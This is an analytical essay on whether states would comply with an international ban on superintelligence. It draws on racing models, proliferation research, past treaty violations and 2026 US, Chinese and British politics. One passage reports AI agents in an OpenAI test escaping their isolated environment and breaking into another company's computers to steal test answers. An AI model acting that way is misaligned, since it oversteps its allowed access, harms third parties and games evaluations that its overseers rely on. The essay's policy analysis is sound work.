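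Bostrom and colleagues suggest several ways to avoid the curse. People can share their evidence before anyone acts, though they may still disagree afterwards. They can also consider that anyone who is alone in favor, after everyone else has looked at similar evidence and refused, has probably made a mistake. In one version of the model, it is best for each of two people to act only if their estimate is above 0.54, and for each of four to act only if it is above 1. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, objects to treating the curse as a flaw that applies to all agents, since people who know they are fallible can correct for it.

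This correction might restrain a leader who sincerely misjudges the risk, but it would do little to restrain one who prizes victory or fears a coup. That leader may accept everyone else's estimate of q and build superintelligence anyway.

Members of a group can also agree to follow a joint decision even if they privately disagree with it. American microbiologists did something like this in 1974, when they suspended research on recombinant DNA until a conference the next year could settle on safety guidelines. Under a ban on superintelligence, a leader who thought the danger exaggerated would likewise have to comply. But a joint decision doesn't protect the others if one member will ignore it, as in Bostrom and colleagues' example of five countries voting on a plan to cool the planet when one is determined to proceed whatever the result.

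The unilateralist's curse also applies to vetoes. If every member of a group has to agree before it can act, the most reluctant member can stop it from acting. On the MIRI draft's Executive Council, a leader who discounted the danger could block a joint response without building superintelligence.

The states closest to superintelligence are also likely to include those whose leaders worry least about it, because a government that considers it too dangerous may never acquire the means to build it. A survey of all the world's governments would therefore make the ban look safer than it is. Bostrom and colleagues make a similar point about votes, which would be skewed if only those able to act could take part.

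### More competitors, and better-informed ones

One defector can also make cautious states careless if they respond by joining a race. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) studies how the danger of such a race depends on the number of competitors and on what they know.

In their model, n teams race to build the first AI. Each team has a capability, c, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to μ, and chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 to 1. The team with the highest c − s wins, so a team can make up for weak capability by neglecting safety. When μ is high, capability affects who wins more than safety does. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team's AI works, where e is the level of enmity between teams. When e is 1, a team considers a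 rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team reduces its safety by a tiny amount, ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of letting a rival win is worth se, so the gain is εse/μ. The team would have won anyway in one case out of n, and in those cases it has made a disaster more likely, which costs ε/n. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the cost, at

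s = μ / (en).

The chance of disaster is therefore 1 − μ/(en), or zero if μ is at least en. Armstrong and colleagues derive similar formulas for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. When μ is 2, the chances of disaster are as follows.

| What each team knows | 2 teams, e = 1 | 5 teams, e = 1 | 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 5 teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
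| Only its own | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

In this model, more teams, more enmity between them and more information all make the race more dangerous. A team that knows it is weak takes more risks to compensate, and a leading team that sees a rival close behind neglects safety to stay in front. Ignorance is always the safest condition, because no team knows when neglecting safety would help it win.

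The other patterns have exceptions. If teams know only their own capability and skill matters a lot, adding competitors can make the race safer. With μ at 5 and e at 0.5, going from two teams to five cuts the chance of disaster from 3 percent to about 1 percent, because the winner is more likely to be a strong team that didn't need to take risks. When skill matters little and enmity is low, teams that know everyone's capability can be safer than teams that know only their own.

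The result about information concerns a race in which every team has already decided to build, so it may not count against inspections under a ban. It would matter mainly if the ban collapsed, because governments would then know from the inspectors' reports how close their rivals were. Roussel and colleagues expect a moratorium to be harder to sustain with more states and easier to sustain when it is unclear who is ahead, but they haven't yet added either factor to their own model.

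Armstrong and colleagues do not model enmity above 1, where a leader would prefer a disaster to a rival's victory. They also assume that every team knows of the danger. A leader who discounted it would cut safety further and be more likely to finish first, so the winning AI would tend to come from the least careful team.

### Which leaders wanted the bomb

Nuclear weapons offer the best record of how leaders decide whether to acquire a dangerous technology. Most leaders who could have acquired them did not. The political scientist Jacques Hymans notes that forecasters in the 1960s expected between fifteen and twenty-five nuclear states by the end of the 1970s. There were still fewer than ten when he wrote *The Psychology of Nuclear Proliferation* decades later. Hymans doubts that treaties were the main reason, because far more states could build the bomb than did even before the nonproliferation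 regime had much influence. He thinks most leaders lacked the desire or the certainty to take such a step.

Leaders who wanted the bomb were usually what Hymans calls "oppositional nationalists." They see their nation as naturally at odds with a foreign enemy and as at least its equal. The first belief produces fear and the second pride, and together these create a desire for the bomb that goes beyond calculation. In an article for Smith College, Hymans mentions a list of thirty-four dilemmas that Indian elites were debating as they considered going nuclear. He argues that leaders faced with so many considerations look inside themselves for direction instead of adding up the pros and cons.

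If Hymans is right, the break-even formula is better at describing what a leader's choice implies than how the leader makes it. Fear of the enemy makes defeat look worse, and pride could make a leader confident that the nation's own scientists would keep control. New evidence about AI would then have to overcome a view of the nation that the leader held long before hearing about superintelligence.

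Such leaders seem to be rare. Hymans studied dozens of leaders in France, Australia, Argentina and India, and in his *Conclusion* he identifies only five who were clearly oppositional nationalists. Two of them, Pierre Mendès France and Atal Behari Vajpayee, made the crucial decisions to arm France and India with nuclear weapons. A third, John Gorton, tried to arm Australia, but his cabinet resisted and he failed. It is therefore not absurd to estimate that around 5 percent of leaders would build a superintelligence, although these four countries are not a random sample and superintelligence might appeal to different people than a bomb does.

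Mendès France and Vajpayee led democracies, so the list of likely defectors can't be limited to dictators. Still, some dictators do seem more likely to try. *Making it Personal* (Way and Weeks 2012), a draft of an article published in 2014, examined the years 1946 to 2009. It separated "personalist" dictatorships, in which one person dominates the state, from those in which a party or a group of officers can restrain the leader. Its measure included whether the leader personally controlled the security forces and whether the top party body merely approved the leader's decisions.

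Way and Weeks found that personalist regimes were pursuing the bomb in 5.4 percent of their years in power according to one list of nuclear programs, and 7 percent according to another. For all other governments, the figures were 2.7 and 2.1 percent. Slow, incompetent programs could have inflated the difference by adding years of pursuit. Libya's, for example, lasted more than thirty years without success. Way and Weeks therefore also examined how often regimes started programs. In a basic version of that analysis, a personalist regime was about two and a half times as likely as another government to start one in a given year. This result is less certain because the lists include only 17 and 15 program starts. The published article, *Making It Personal* (2014), likewise concludes that personalist regimes are substantially more likely to pursue nuclear weapons.

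Way and Weeks's explanation is that a bomb lets a personalist ruler deter the foreign intervention he fears without strengthening generals who might overthrow him. He also has few colleagues who can refuse to fund the program or complain about sanctions. Members of his inner circle often owe everything to him and expect to fall with him. In other regimes, subordinates might stop a doomed leader from gambling, but these may share his reasons to do it.

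Much of this would apply to superintelligence, though a ruler who keeps his army weak because he trusts nobody has good reason to be wary of a machine that could outwit him. He might still build one if he thought it would obey him better than his generals do. Personalist rule may also make the attempt less likely to succeed. Braut-Hegghammer notes in *Why some dictators get nuclear weapons* that such leaders dominate decisions at the expense of formal state institutions, and that some dictators' nuclear projects failed spectacularly.

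A leader's past can also matter. A 2015 post on Arms Control Wonk, a blog about nuclear weapons, reported research finding that leaders who had once taken part in a rebellion were five times as likely to pursue the bomb as similar leaders who had not. The researchers think that former rebels care especially about national independence and trust allies less. Under a ban, such leaders would have to rely on foreign inspectors and other governments' promises.

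### When an enforcer has doubts

Leaders who are supposed to stop a defector can discount the danger too. In *All Options on the Table*, Whitlark (2021) studied how American presidents and Israeli prime ministers responded to other countries' nuclear programs. She concluded that a leader considers a preventive attack only if they believe the spread of nuclear weapons is destabilizing. In her account, the leader's beliefs matter more than institutions and the balance of power.

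Her clearest comparison is between two presidents who faced the same Chinese nuclear program. John F. Kennedy had long feared the spread of nuclear weapons, doubted that anyone could deter Mao, and considered a range of military options. Lyndon B. Johnson was more confident in deterrence, and as the first Chinese test approached in 1964, he decided not to act. How well the United States could deter China therefore depended partly on who was president, which changed within a day when Kennedy was assassinated.

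In *Article Review 91*, Volpe (2018) reviews an earlier article by Whitlark and finds the comparison persuasive but incomplete. Kennedy had already ordered the studies of military action, so Johnson may have read them and decided it was too late. After the Chinese test, Johnson also appointed a committee that explored the use of force. Volpe adds that few American officials have been relaxed about the spread of nuclear weapons, so optimism can't explain why preventive attacks are so rare. Under George H. W. Bush, senior officials would not consider using force against North Korea, even though several were deeply worried about proliferation, because they feared that discussing it would spoil their diplomacy.

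A state that wants to defect from a ban on superintelligence may only need to wait until one important member of the coalition elects or appoints a leader who thinks the danger is exaggerated, or who believes in it but still prefers to negotiate.

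## Why states broke earlier weapons bans

Most governments that broke earlier weapons bans knew how dangerous the weapons were, but expected them to harm mostly other people. A bomb or a nerve agent was unlikely to destroy the government that owned it and might help that government survive. The Soviet biological weapons program is harder to explain this way, because its weapons could also have killed Soviet citizens.

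### North Korea's path to the bomb

North Korea joined the NPT in December 1985, promising not to build nuclear weapons. *Pursuit of Deterrence* (Eckel 2024) attributes the decision to foreign pressure, including from the Soviet Union, an ally that wanted international safeguards on North Korea's reactor. In 1986, a reactor that could produce plutonium began operating at Yongbyon.

Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) arrived in 1992 and soon found signs that North Korea had more plutonium than it admitted. The plutonium and waste it had declared did not match the agency's own analysis, according to the IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards*. North Korea refused to open two sites that seemed to hold nuclear waste. In March 1993 it announced that it would leave the NPT, but it suspended the withdrawal in June. In May 1994 it hastily unloaded the reactor's fuel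 in a way that kept inspectors from working out how much plutonium it might have diverted.

The United States and North Korea defused the crisis in October 1994 with a deal called the Agreed Framework. North Korea froze its reactor and the plant that extracted plutonium from the fuel, and agreed to dismantle them eventually. In return, the United States promised to arrange for new reactors less suited to making bombs, and to provide fuel oil until they were ready. The deal temporarily froze plutonium production, according to the Arms Control Association's *The U.S.-North Korean Agreed Framework at a Glance*. But North Korea had to comply fully with its safeguards agreement before it could receive the main reactor parts, due in 2005. The IAEA estimated that checking North Korea's original declaration would take three to four years, and North Korea refused to discuss a program for the work.

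In October 2002, American officials announced that North Korea had admitted to a program to enrich uranium, another route to a bomb. The consortium building the reactors suspended oil deliveries in November, according to the Arms Control Association's *North Korea Chronology*. In December, North Korea ended the freeze, cut the inspectors' seals and ordered the inspectors to leave. On January 10, 2003, it announced that it was leaving the NPT immediately, although the treaty requires three months' notice. No state had withdrawn before. By then both governments had abandoned the 1994 deal, according to the Nautilus Institute's *DPRK Briefing Book*.

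The United Nations Security Council responded in April 2003 by expressing "concern." North Korea tested a nuclear device on October 9, 2006, and the Council imposed sanctions five days later. North Korea shut down Yongbyon in 2007 under a new agreement, but those talks ended in 2009 because, according to The Cipher Brief's *North Korea’s Nuclear Weapons Are a Threat to All Nations* (2023), it would not let monitors inspect suspected sites elsewhere. North Korea had about 60 warheads by January 2026, according to an estimate in The Korea Herald's *Deployed nuclear warheads rise as NK expands arsenal* (2026).

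Most analysts think North Korea's leaders wanted the bomb in order to stay in power. Wolfsthal (2017), in *How to Reason With a Nuclear Rogue*, wrote that North Korea is "not a suicidal state" and seems to want nuclear weapons to preserve the regime. Eckel traces the motive to the Cuban missile crisis, which made North Korea's leaders doubt that the Soviet Union would fight to protect them. In 2003 the government's news agency, KCNA, gave a similar reason, saying that North Korea had accepted inspections on the premise that no NPT member would pose a nuclear threat to it. In March 2026 Kim Jong Un said that the American war with Iran proved he was right to keep his weapons (Ada Derana, *Kim Jong Un says Iran war justifies North Koreas decision*, 2026).

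Hwee-rhak Park, one of the scholars Eckel reviews, disagrees and thinks North Korea wants to expel American forces and reunify the peninsula by war. But a government with that aim would also need to survive to achieve it.

North Korea's leaders therefore probably agreed with everyone else about what a nuclear war would do. That was a reason to build the bomb, because a bomb deters an enemy only if the enemy fears it. A shared fear of superintelligence would not give a government the same reason to build it, unless the government thought it could control the system or use the threat of an uncontrolled one to frighten others.

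Inspectors found the first discrepancies 14 years before North Korea's test, so late detection was not the problem either. The country lost the promised reactors and oil and came under sanctions, but its leaders evidently thought the bomb was worth it.

### The rest of the nuclear record

North Korea is the only state to have joined the NPT without nuclear weapons and then built them. Eight other states have them. The treaty recognizes five of these (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China) as nuclear powers because they tested weapons before 1967. The other three, India, Pakistan and Israel, never joined.

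India feared China, which first tested a bomb in 1964, and objected to a treaty that let five countries keep their weapons. Pakistan feared India, and Israel feared its Arab neighbors. If states agreed to ban superintelligence before anyone built it, the ban could avoid India's objection. Other governments might still resent the special powers the MIRI draft gives the United States and China.

South Africa secretly built six nuclear weapons while it was outside the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, then dismantled them and joined in 1991. Its government had feared Soviet and Cuban involvement in southern Africa, but that threat had faded. A government that built an uncontrollable superintelligence might not be able to reverse its decision as South Africa did.

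### The Soviet biological weapons program

When the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972, it was already starting a large expansion of its biological weapons program. The convention forbids states to develop, produce or stockpile such weapons. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, places the decision to expand the program between 1969 and 1971. A secret order in 1971 created Biopreparat, an organization that posed as a civilian biotechnology enterprise but reported to the military.

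The Soviet program became the largest and most sophisticated that any country has run, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, which summarizes a book by Leitenberg and Zilinskas. Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat official who later defected, wrote in *Biohazard* that the Soviet Union stockpiled hundreds of tons of anthrax and dozens of tons of plague and smallpox.

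Soviet planners kept this program even more secret than nuclear weapons, because the convention was about to make it illegal. Zilinskas thinks only a few people on the General Staff knew about it at the start. Weapons kept secret could not deter anyone, but the Soviet Union could hope to gain surprise by using them in a war, especially against the survivors of a nuclear exchange.

Many people in the Soviet program believed that the United States was cheating too, although President Nixon had ended the American program in 1969 and reporters had watched its weapons being destroyed. In August 1972 a Soviet delegation visited a former American weapons site that was becoming a cancer laboratory, but the delegation's leader complained that the visit was superficial. Former Soviet scientists told Leitenberg and Zilinskas that the KGB, the Soviet security service, had required them to attend briefings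 on a supposedly continuing American program. The United States had encouraged this suspicion in the late 1960s with a disinformation campaign falsely implying that it had a secret program. Leitenberg and Zilinskas call the campaign "a horrendous mistake," according to the Federation of American Scientists.

Mistrust is only part of the explanation. Zilinskas thinks the heads of Soviet intelligence must have known that the Americans had ended their program, though they may not have told the officials below them. He also describes people who had their own reasons to promote the Soviet program. The biochemist Yuri Ovchinnikov, an adviser to the Politburo, wanted money to modernize Soviet biology. He reportedly said that the party's leaders would not pay for ten new medicines, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support." General Yefim Smirnov, who ran the existing program, had to defend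 it against officers who thought it useless now that the country had nuclear weapons. Both men stood to gain if their superiors believed that the Americans were cheating.

In the stag hunt, a state should comply once it has good evidence that its rival is complying. Here the evidence was good and partly public, but it had to reach leaders through organizations that benefited from doubting it. And a leader who did believe it might have found the program more attractive, because a surprise weapon is more useful against a country that has given up its own. For such a leader, the game was closer to a prisoner's dilemma. A ban on superintelligence could face the same problem if the scientists and intelligence officers who assess a rival's compliance also want their own country to build superintelligence.

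Western governments learned how large the program was only when insiders defected. A 1979 anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk had raised suspicion, but the Soviet Union blamed contaminated meat. In 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, the first defector from Biopreparat, revealed an effort ten times larger than American or British intelligence had estimated, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Alibek defected in 1992, the same year President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the Soviet Union had violated the convention.

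Pasechnik defected seventeen years after the signing. The convention had no inspectors, and the Soviet Union faced almost no penalty before it collapsed for other reasons. Yeltsin tried to close the program, but the defense ministry kept its biological institutes running in secret. Zilinskas reports that Russia again denied the program's existence after Vladimir Putin came to power.

### Syria's hidden chemical weapons

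In August 2013, rockets filled with the nerve agent sarin killed an estimated 1,400 people in Ghouta, near Damascus. Syrian President Bashar al-Assad's government joined the Chemical Weapons Convention that year to ward off airstrikes, according to the Associated Press' *Watchdog says dozens of Assad-era chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026), and declared chemical weapons at 26 sites. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which monitors the convention, oversaw the removal and destruction of about 1,300 tons of declared chemicals.

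But Assad had kept some of his arsenal. The Arms Control Association's *OPCW Investigation Confirms Syria Responsible for Three Chemical Attacks in 2017* describes sarin and chlorine attacks by Syria's air force on the town of Ltamenah. The OPCW (2023) concluded that a military helicopter dropped chlorine cylinders on apartment buildings in Douma in April 2018, killing 43 people whom investigators could name. The United States responded with airstrikes to the Douma attack and to a sarin attack on Khan Shaykhun the year before. Members of the convention suspended some of Syria's rights in 2021.

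The OPCW doubted Syria's declaration from the beginning. Syria amended it 20 times, and 26 questions were still open in October 2024, according to SNHR, a Syrian human rights group. Inspectors could not answer them while Assad ruled. His government fell in December 2024, and in May 2026 inspectors working with its successor found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets. *Hidden chemical weapons sites emerge in Syria amid fragile security transition* (Military Times, 2026) reports that some were of the types Assad's forces had used in Ghouta, Ltamenah and Khan Shaykhun, and that more than 100 other sites may be connected to the program. The new authorities have since destroyed at least 42 bombs, according to *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge* (Al-Monitor, 2026). Even so, Syria's ambassador to the OPCW told *Arms Control Today* that he did not expect ever to have a completely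 accurate declaration (Flatoff, *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria*, 2026).

Assad used sarin because it was deadly, and its victims were mostly civilians in areas held by his opponents. He joined the Chemical Weapons Convention because he feared American bombs, so he needed to give up only enough to make an attack unlikely. The threat still kept 1,300 tons of chemicals off the battlefield. The MIRI draft would also pressure reluctant states to join, but a government that joined for Assad's reasons might surrender its visible data centers and hide a smaller one.

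### CFC-11 from eastern China

Cheating has occurred under the Montreal Protocol, which addresses a global danger but does not ban a weapon. CFC-11, a gas that manufacturers once used to make insulating foam, destroys the ozone layer. Governments reported that they had ended all production by 2010. Old foam and refrigeration equipment still leaked the gas, but scientists expected its concentration in the air to fall faster as those leaks dwindled. By 2013 it was falling more slowly.

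Scientists detected the problem from 13 remote measuring stations around the world. They then used wind patterns to trace polluted air reaching two stations in East Asia, mainly to the Chinese provinces of Shandong and Hebei. According to NOAA's *Factsheet for two papers that will appear in Nature* (2021), global emissions rose from about 56,000 tonnes a year in 2008–2012 to about 70,000 in the peak years after 2013, while emissions from eastern China rose from about 7,000 to about 15,000.

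Scientists announced the increase in 2018. Chinese authorities inspected factories and reported arrests, seizures and demolitions of production plants, but said they had found only small amounts of banned chemicals, according to idw, a German science news service. In 2019 global emissions fell to about 52,000 tonnes and those from eastern China to about 5,000. NOAA attributes about 60 percent of the global fall to eastern China, plus or minus 30 percentage points. Nobody has located the source of the rest, because the measuring stations do not cover the whole world.

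There is no evidence that China's government chose to break the Protocol. Private firms were probably making the gas to save money, and each would have suffered only a tiny part of the harm it caused by damaging the ozone layer. We don't know whether the owners thought about that harm. The government had promised to control the firms, just as a party to the MIRI draft would promise to stop anyone in its territory from building superintelligence. A state could therefore fail to comply without any leader deciding to defect.

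The emissions were exposed about five years after they began to rise, which was soon enough because ozone loss is gradual. NOAA expects the episode to add less than 2.5 percent to the ozone-destroying chlorine in the atmosphere if emissions stay down. Scientists could also sample the air without China's permission, but inspecting a computer program without a state's permission is much harder.

### Weapons that protect their owners

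| Case | Who bore the harm or would have | Did the violator see the danger? | When others found out | What it cost the violator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North Korea | Its enemies, and North Korea itself if they retaliated | Yes | 1992, 14 years before the first test | Sanctions and the loss of reactors and oil |
| Soviet Union | Its enemies, and some Soviet citizens | Yes, but thought it manageable | Full scale revealed from 1989, 17 years after signing | Almost nothing |
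| Syria | Mostly civilians in opposition areas | Yes | Doubts from 2014; hidden weapons found in 2026 | American airstrikes and lost treaty rights |
| Firms in eastern China | Everyone, gradually | Unknown | 2018, about five years after emissions rose | Arrests, seizures and demolished plants |

None of these violators expected success to destroy them. North Korea's arsenal makes an invasion less likely, and Assad's chemical weapons helped him fight a civil war. In the break-even formula, both governments had a large W, and much of the harm their weapons could do did not count toward their own D. Advocates of a ban on superintelligence can fairly argue that states would be less tempted to break it than this record suggests. If nobody can control a superintelligence, it would not protect its owner, and a government that understood this would have nothing to gain from defying the ban the way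 North Korea defied the NPT.

The Soviet program is the best evidence against that argument, because pathogens also endanger the people who make them. According to Zilinskas, a scientist at the Soviet military's biological institute accidentally infected himself with plague in 1937 and traveled to Moscow before he had symptoms. He infected two other people, and all three died. In the early 1970s smallpox escaped from a weapons test on an island in the Aral Sea and killed several people in the port of Aralsk. In 1979 a leak at a military anthrax plant in Sverdlovsk killed at least 64 people.

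After the plague deaths, government officials decided the institute was a danger to Moscow and moved it to an island in a lake about 350 kilometers away. After the Sverdlovsk leak, they moved production to Kazakhstan. They treated the danger to their own citizens as a reason for better precautions, and the work went on for decades.

Soviet leaders had some grounds for thinking they could survive their own biological weapons. Almost all Soviet citizens had been vaccinated against smallpox, and an ocean separated them from the United States. China was a harder target because it shared a border with the Soviet Union. Zilinskas reasons that planners would have had to avoid contagious diseases there, and notes that the program developed a weapon from Marburg virus, which he classes as noncontagious. The program's worst accident killed dozens of people, and no Soviet leader seems to have thought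 the program might end humanity.

The Soviet record suggests that leaders who accept that a technology could kill their own people may still build it if their scientists tell them they can contain it. A government could treat superintelligence the same way. It could put its project in an isolated data center, cut the connections to the outside world, and conclude that it had dealt with the danger, as Soviet officials thought they had dealt with plague. A few accidents might lead only to stricter rules at the site. Yudkowsky and Soares would say that superintelligence is different from plague because there is no vaccine against it and no island remote enough to contain it, but a government does not have to agree.

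### How much cheating a ban can survive

All four agreements outlived the violations. The NPT still restrains most of the world even though North Korea left, and the Biological Weapons Convention survived two decades of cheating by one of the states that had sponsored it. The agreements lasted because each violation did limited harm. North Korea's 60 warheads make the world more dangerous, but the world still benefits from the many states that have none.

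A ban on superintelligence might have no such margin for error, because one completed violation could kill everyone. Even a record as good as the NPT's, with one failure among more than 180 states that promised not to build the bomb, might not be enough. Fast detection would also matter much more, because a covert AI project that stayed hidden for as long as the CFC-11 producers did, let alone as long as Biopreparat, might have time to finish.

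The MIRI draft sets low limits to leave some margin. A state caught training a model slightly above them would probably still be far from superintelligence, much as North Korea in 1992 had undeclared plutonium but no tested bomb. Other states could survive many such violations if they stopped each one early. They had 14 years to stop North Korea and tried negotiations, inspections and a promise of new reactors, but it still built a bomb.

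## Whether governments share the perception of danger

Neither the United States nor China has agreed that nobody should build superintelligence. President Donald Trump has called the idea of AI destroying humanity a hoax. President Xi Jinping says that AI must always remain under human control, but a leader could say that while planning to build and control a superintelligence. Individual legislators in Washington and London have proposed bans, which go much further than anything Trump or Xi has accepted.

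### The warnings of September 2026

In September 2026, people inside the AI industry began publicly asking governments to act. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned early that month and said the people building superintelligence believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down. Common Dreams (2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed within an hour and that Elon Musk of xAI wrote "Dario is right." The heads of Microsoft and Google DeepMind also endorsed the call, according to NDTV's *Don't Build Frankenstein And Then Ask For Regulation*.

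One of Amodei's reasons was that Anthropic's AI systems were doing more and more of the work of developing their successors. There had also been an alarming accident in July, during an internal OpenAI test. Without being told to, some of about 1,200 AI agents broke out of their isolated environment and into the computers of another company, Hugging Face, to steal the test answers.

Tan predicted that AI disasters short of extinction would not slow a race. The July break-in is a weak test of that prediction because it killed nobody. It influenced some legislators but did not persuade Trump. Senator Bernie Sanders's office cited the break-in, along with similar incidents at Anthropic and Meta, as a reason for his bill to ban superintelligence, according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026).

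### Trump and Vance

On September 13 a reporter asked Trump whether the AI industry should slow down. He replied, "Whoever wins AI wins," and said that negative forces were raising dangers that would never happen. Republic World's *WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!* reproduces a post from the next day, in which he wrote that a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centers pleased only China, and that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. The New Republic's *Trump Tries to Push AI Conspiracy in Order to Protect His Agenda* quotes another post from that day, in which he used the word "HOAX" and asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them. A warning is usually more credible when it could hurt the person giving it, but Trump treated that risk as a reason for suspicion.

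Trump told the United Nations on September 22 that the United States "totally rejects" a "globalist scheme" to control AI. *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?* (Borenstein, 2026) reports that he compared warnings about AI to warnings about climate change. But in RedState's *Trump* (2026), he also said "we have to be careful" and promised that law enforcement would rein things in if necessary. He seems to accept that AI could cause some harm and to believe that his government could stop it. This view corresponds to a low q and a very high W in the break-even formula.

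His administration's policies fit this description. Executive Order 14363, issued in November 2025, compares the task of achieving technological dominance to the Manhattan Project. Rendall and colleagues think the administration has shown little concern for whether a superintelligence would have the right aims. They also note that it has let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China under certain conditions, which a government wholly committed to a race would probably not do.

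Vice President JD Vance takes the danger somewhat more seriously. In mid-September he told AI developers, "If you're building Frankenstein, stop." He also said that Amodei's concern was sincere. Digi24's *Dacă-l construiești pe Frankenstein, oprește-te*, a Romanian report based on The Guardian's coverage, contrasts Vance's willingness to consider that the risk may be real with Trump's talk of a hoax. Miotti cites the Frankenstein remark as a sign of growing support for an international ban.

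That reading leaves out Vance's main point. He was mocking companies that build something dangerous and then ask for "a one-world governance structure." He wanted them to stop voluntarily or, if it was too late, to build defenses and share them. A ban requires governments to stop companies that won't stop themselves, so Vance's position is incompatible with one even if he is worried. He may not be very worried. Galbraith (2026), in *Vance's "Frankenstein" AI defense is a blueprint for 2028*, calls his half-skepticism an act that other Republicans could copy.

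### Congress after the midterms

Sanders announced his bill on September 3 and unveiled it with Representative Greg Casar on September 23. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would permanently prohibit AI that exceeds human cognitive abilities across most domains or could destroy or disempower humanity. It would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had safety rules in place. People who broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could be dissolved. According to the sponsors' summary in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, American policy would be to seek international agreements and use export controls to prevent superintelligence everywhere.

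Senator Bernie Sanders's bill would ban superintelligence in the United States without waiting for other countries to agree. This is risky if the United States would lose its lead, but it would also show China that Americans were willing to make sacrifices for restraint. Employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the bill. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) rated it unlikely to pass the Republican Congress of the time.

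Democrats won both houses in the November midterms and take control in January 2027. According to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*, Sanders and Casar had said their bill should be a top priority if the party won both houses. In November another Democrat, Representative Yassamin Ansari, also called for a ban. It is too early to know how many of their colleagues agree.

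A new majority in Congress can hold hearings and pass bills, but Trump can veto them, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses. Congress also cannot negotiate a treaty in his place. He hasn't softened since the election. On November 6 he was still praising the "riches" that AI would bring (Porter, *Routed Trump Delivers Bizarre Lecture to ‘Foolish’ Leaders*, 2026), and two weeks later, in Shenzhen, he again opposed global rules (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). The midterms may therefore matter most for what a president elected in 2028 could do.

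### Britain and other governments

Alex Sobel, a British member of Parliament, introduced a bill on September 8 with support from several parties. It would ban superintelligence in Britain and require the government to champion an international ban. ControlAI, Miotti's campaign group, was behind the bill. Miotti reports that three days after Coxon's warning, more than 70 parliamentarians called on Prime Minister Andy Burnham to adopt it. However, the House of Commons alone has 650 members, and Burnham would still have to make the bill government policy.

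Many governments want something weaker than a ban. Before the United Nations meetings in September, leaders of more than 20 countries called for binding safety measures on advanced AI. Gulf News' *Trump at UN opposes global AI rules, calls them ‘globalist scheme’* noted that the United States and China did not sign. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, urged the two countries to start talks like those between Washington and Moscow during the Cold War.

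A politician who accepts the danger of superintelligence may see it as a reason to keep developing AI. In a Canadian parliamentary exchange published on openparliament.ca, a member asks what would happen if Canada restricted AI while Russia or China stayed outside the treaty. The member thinks AI in those countries would almost certainly get out of hand, and concludes that Canada might need advanced models to defend itself.

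### What China says and does

Xi has spoken about control of AI at each of his last two meetings with Trump. In Washington in September, he said that both countries had a responsibility to keep AI development "always under human control," according to Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents*. In Shenzhen on November 19, he called on the two countries to coordinate against AI safety risks and again stressed human control, according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) in the state newspaper Global Times. He has therefore acknowledged, publicly and directly to Trump, that AI might escape control.

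But Chinese officials have not welcomed the warnings from Silicon Valley. Two days after Amodei's essay, China's government warned that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" could undermine global governance of AI. Global Times criticized Amodei and quoted Chinese technology experts who disliked that he treated AI as a national security contest with China. In July Xi had said that no single country should dominate AI, but a leader whose country trails a rival has reason to say this whether or not he fears superintelligence.

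Before the September summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that this was China's position too. Xi's public statements don't confirm this, but they don't contradict it either, since he has not proposed a limit on how capable AI may become.

Rendall and colleagues conclude that China does not yet appear determined to race for superintelligence. They do not yet see as much secrecy or as many technology controls as in the nuclear arms race, and they think China is not obviously acting, at least in public, as if it wanted to build superintelligence first. They quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher on AI governance, who says the story of a Chinese race is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors." Some of those actors may believe the story, while others may be exaggerating. Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which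 stand to gain from policies that favor competition.

The best evidence on the other side comes from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that opposes a moratorium. As Roussel and colleagues recount, it pointed out that Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, had announced a roadmap toward superintelligence with more than $53 billion in investment. The Chinese government may not share his ambition, but it has let him pursue it. A secret state project would also leave little public trace, as the Soviet biological weapons program showed. The evidence from Rendall and colleagues is therefore a good reason to doubt that China is openly racing, but a weaker reason to think it would keep a ban.

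Whether China is racing still matters for American policy, because a leader who wrongly assumes that it is will set p, the chance that the rival will comply, far too low. Rendall and colleagues warn that the assumption could come true if China felt compelled to respond.

### The summits and the word "super intelligence"

The September summit produced a regular US-China dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about incidents. The White House fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), calls them the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a channel for "SI incidents."

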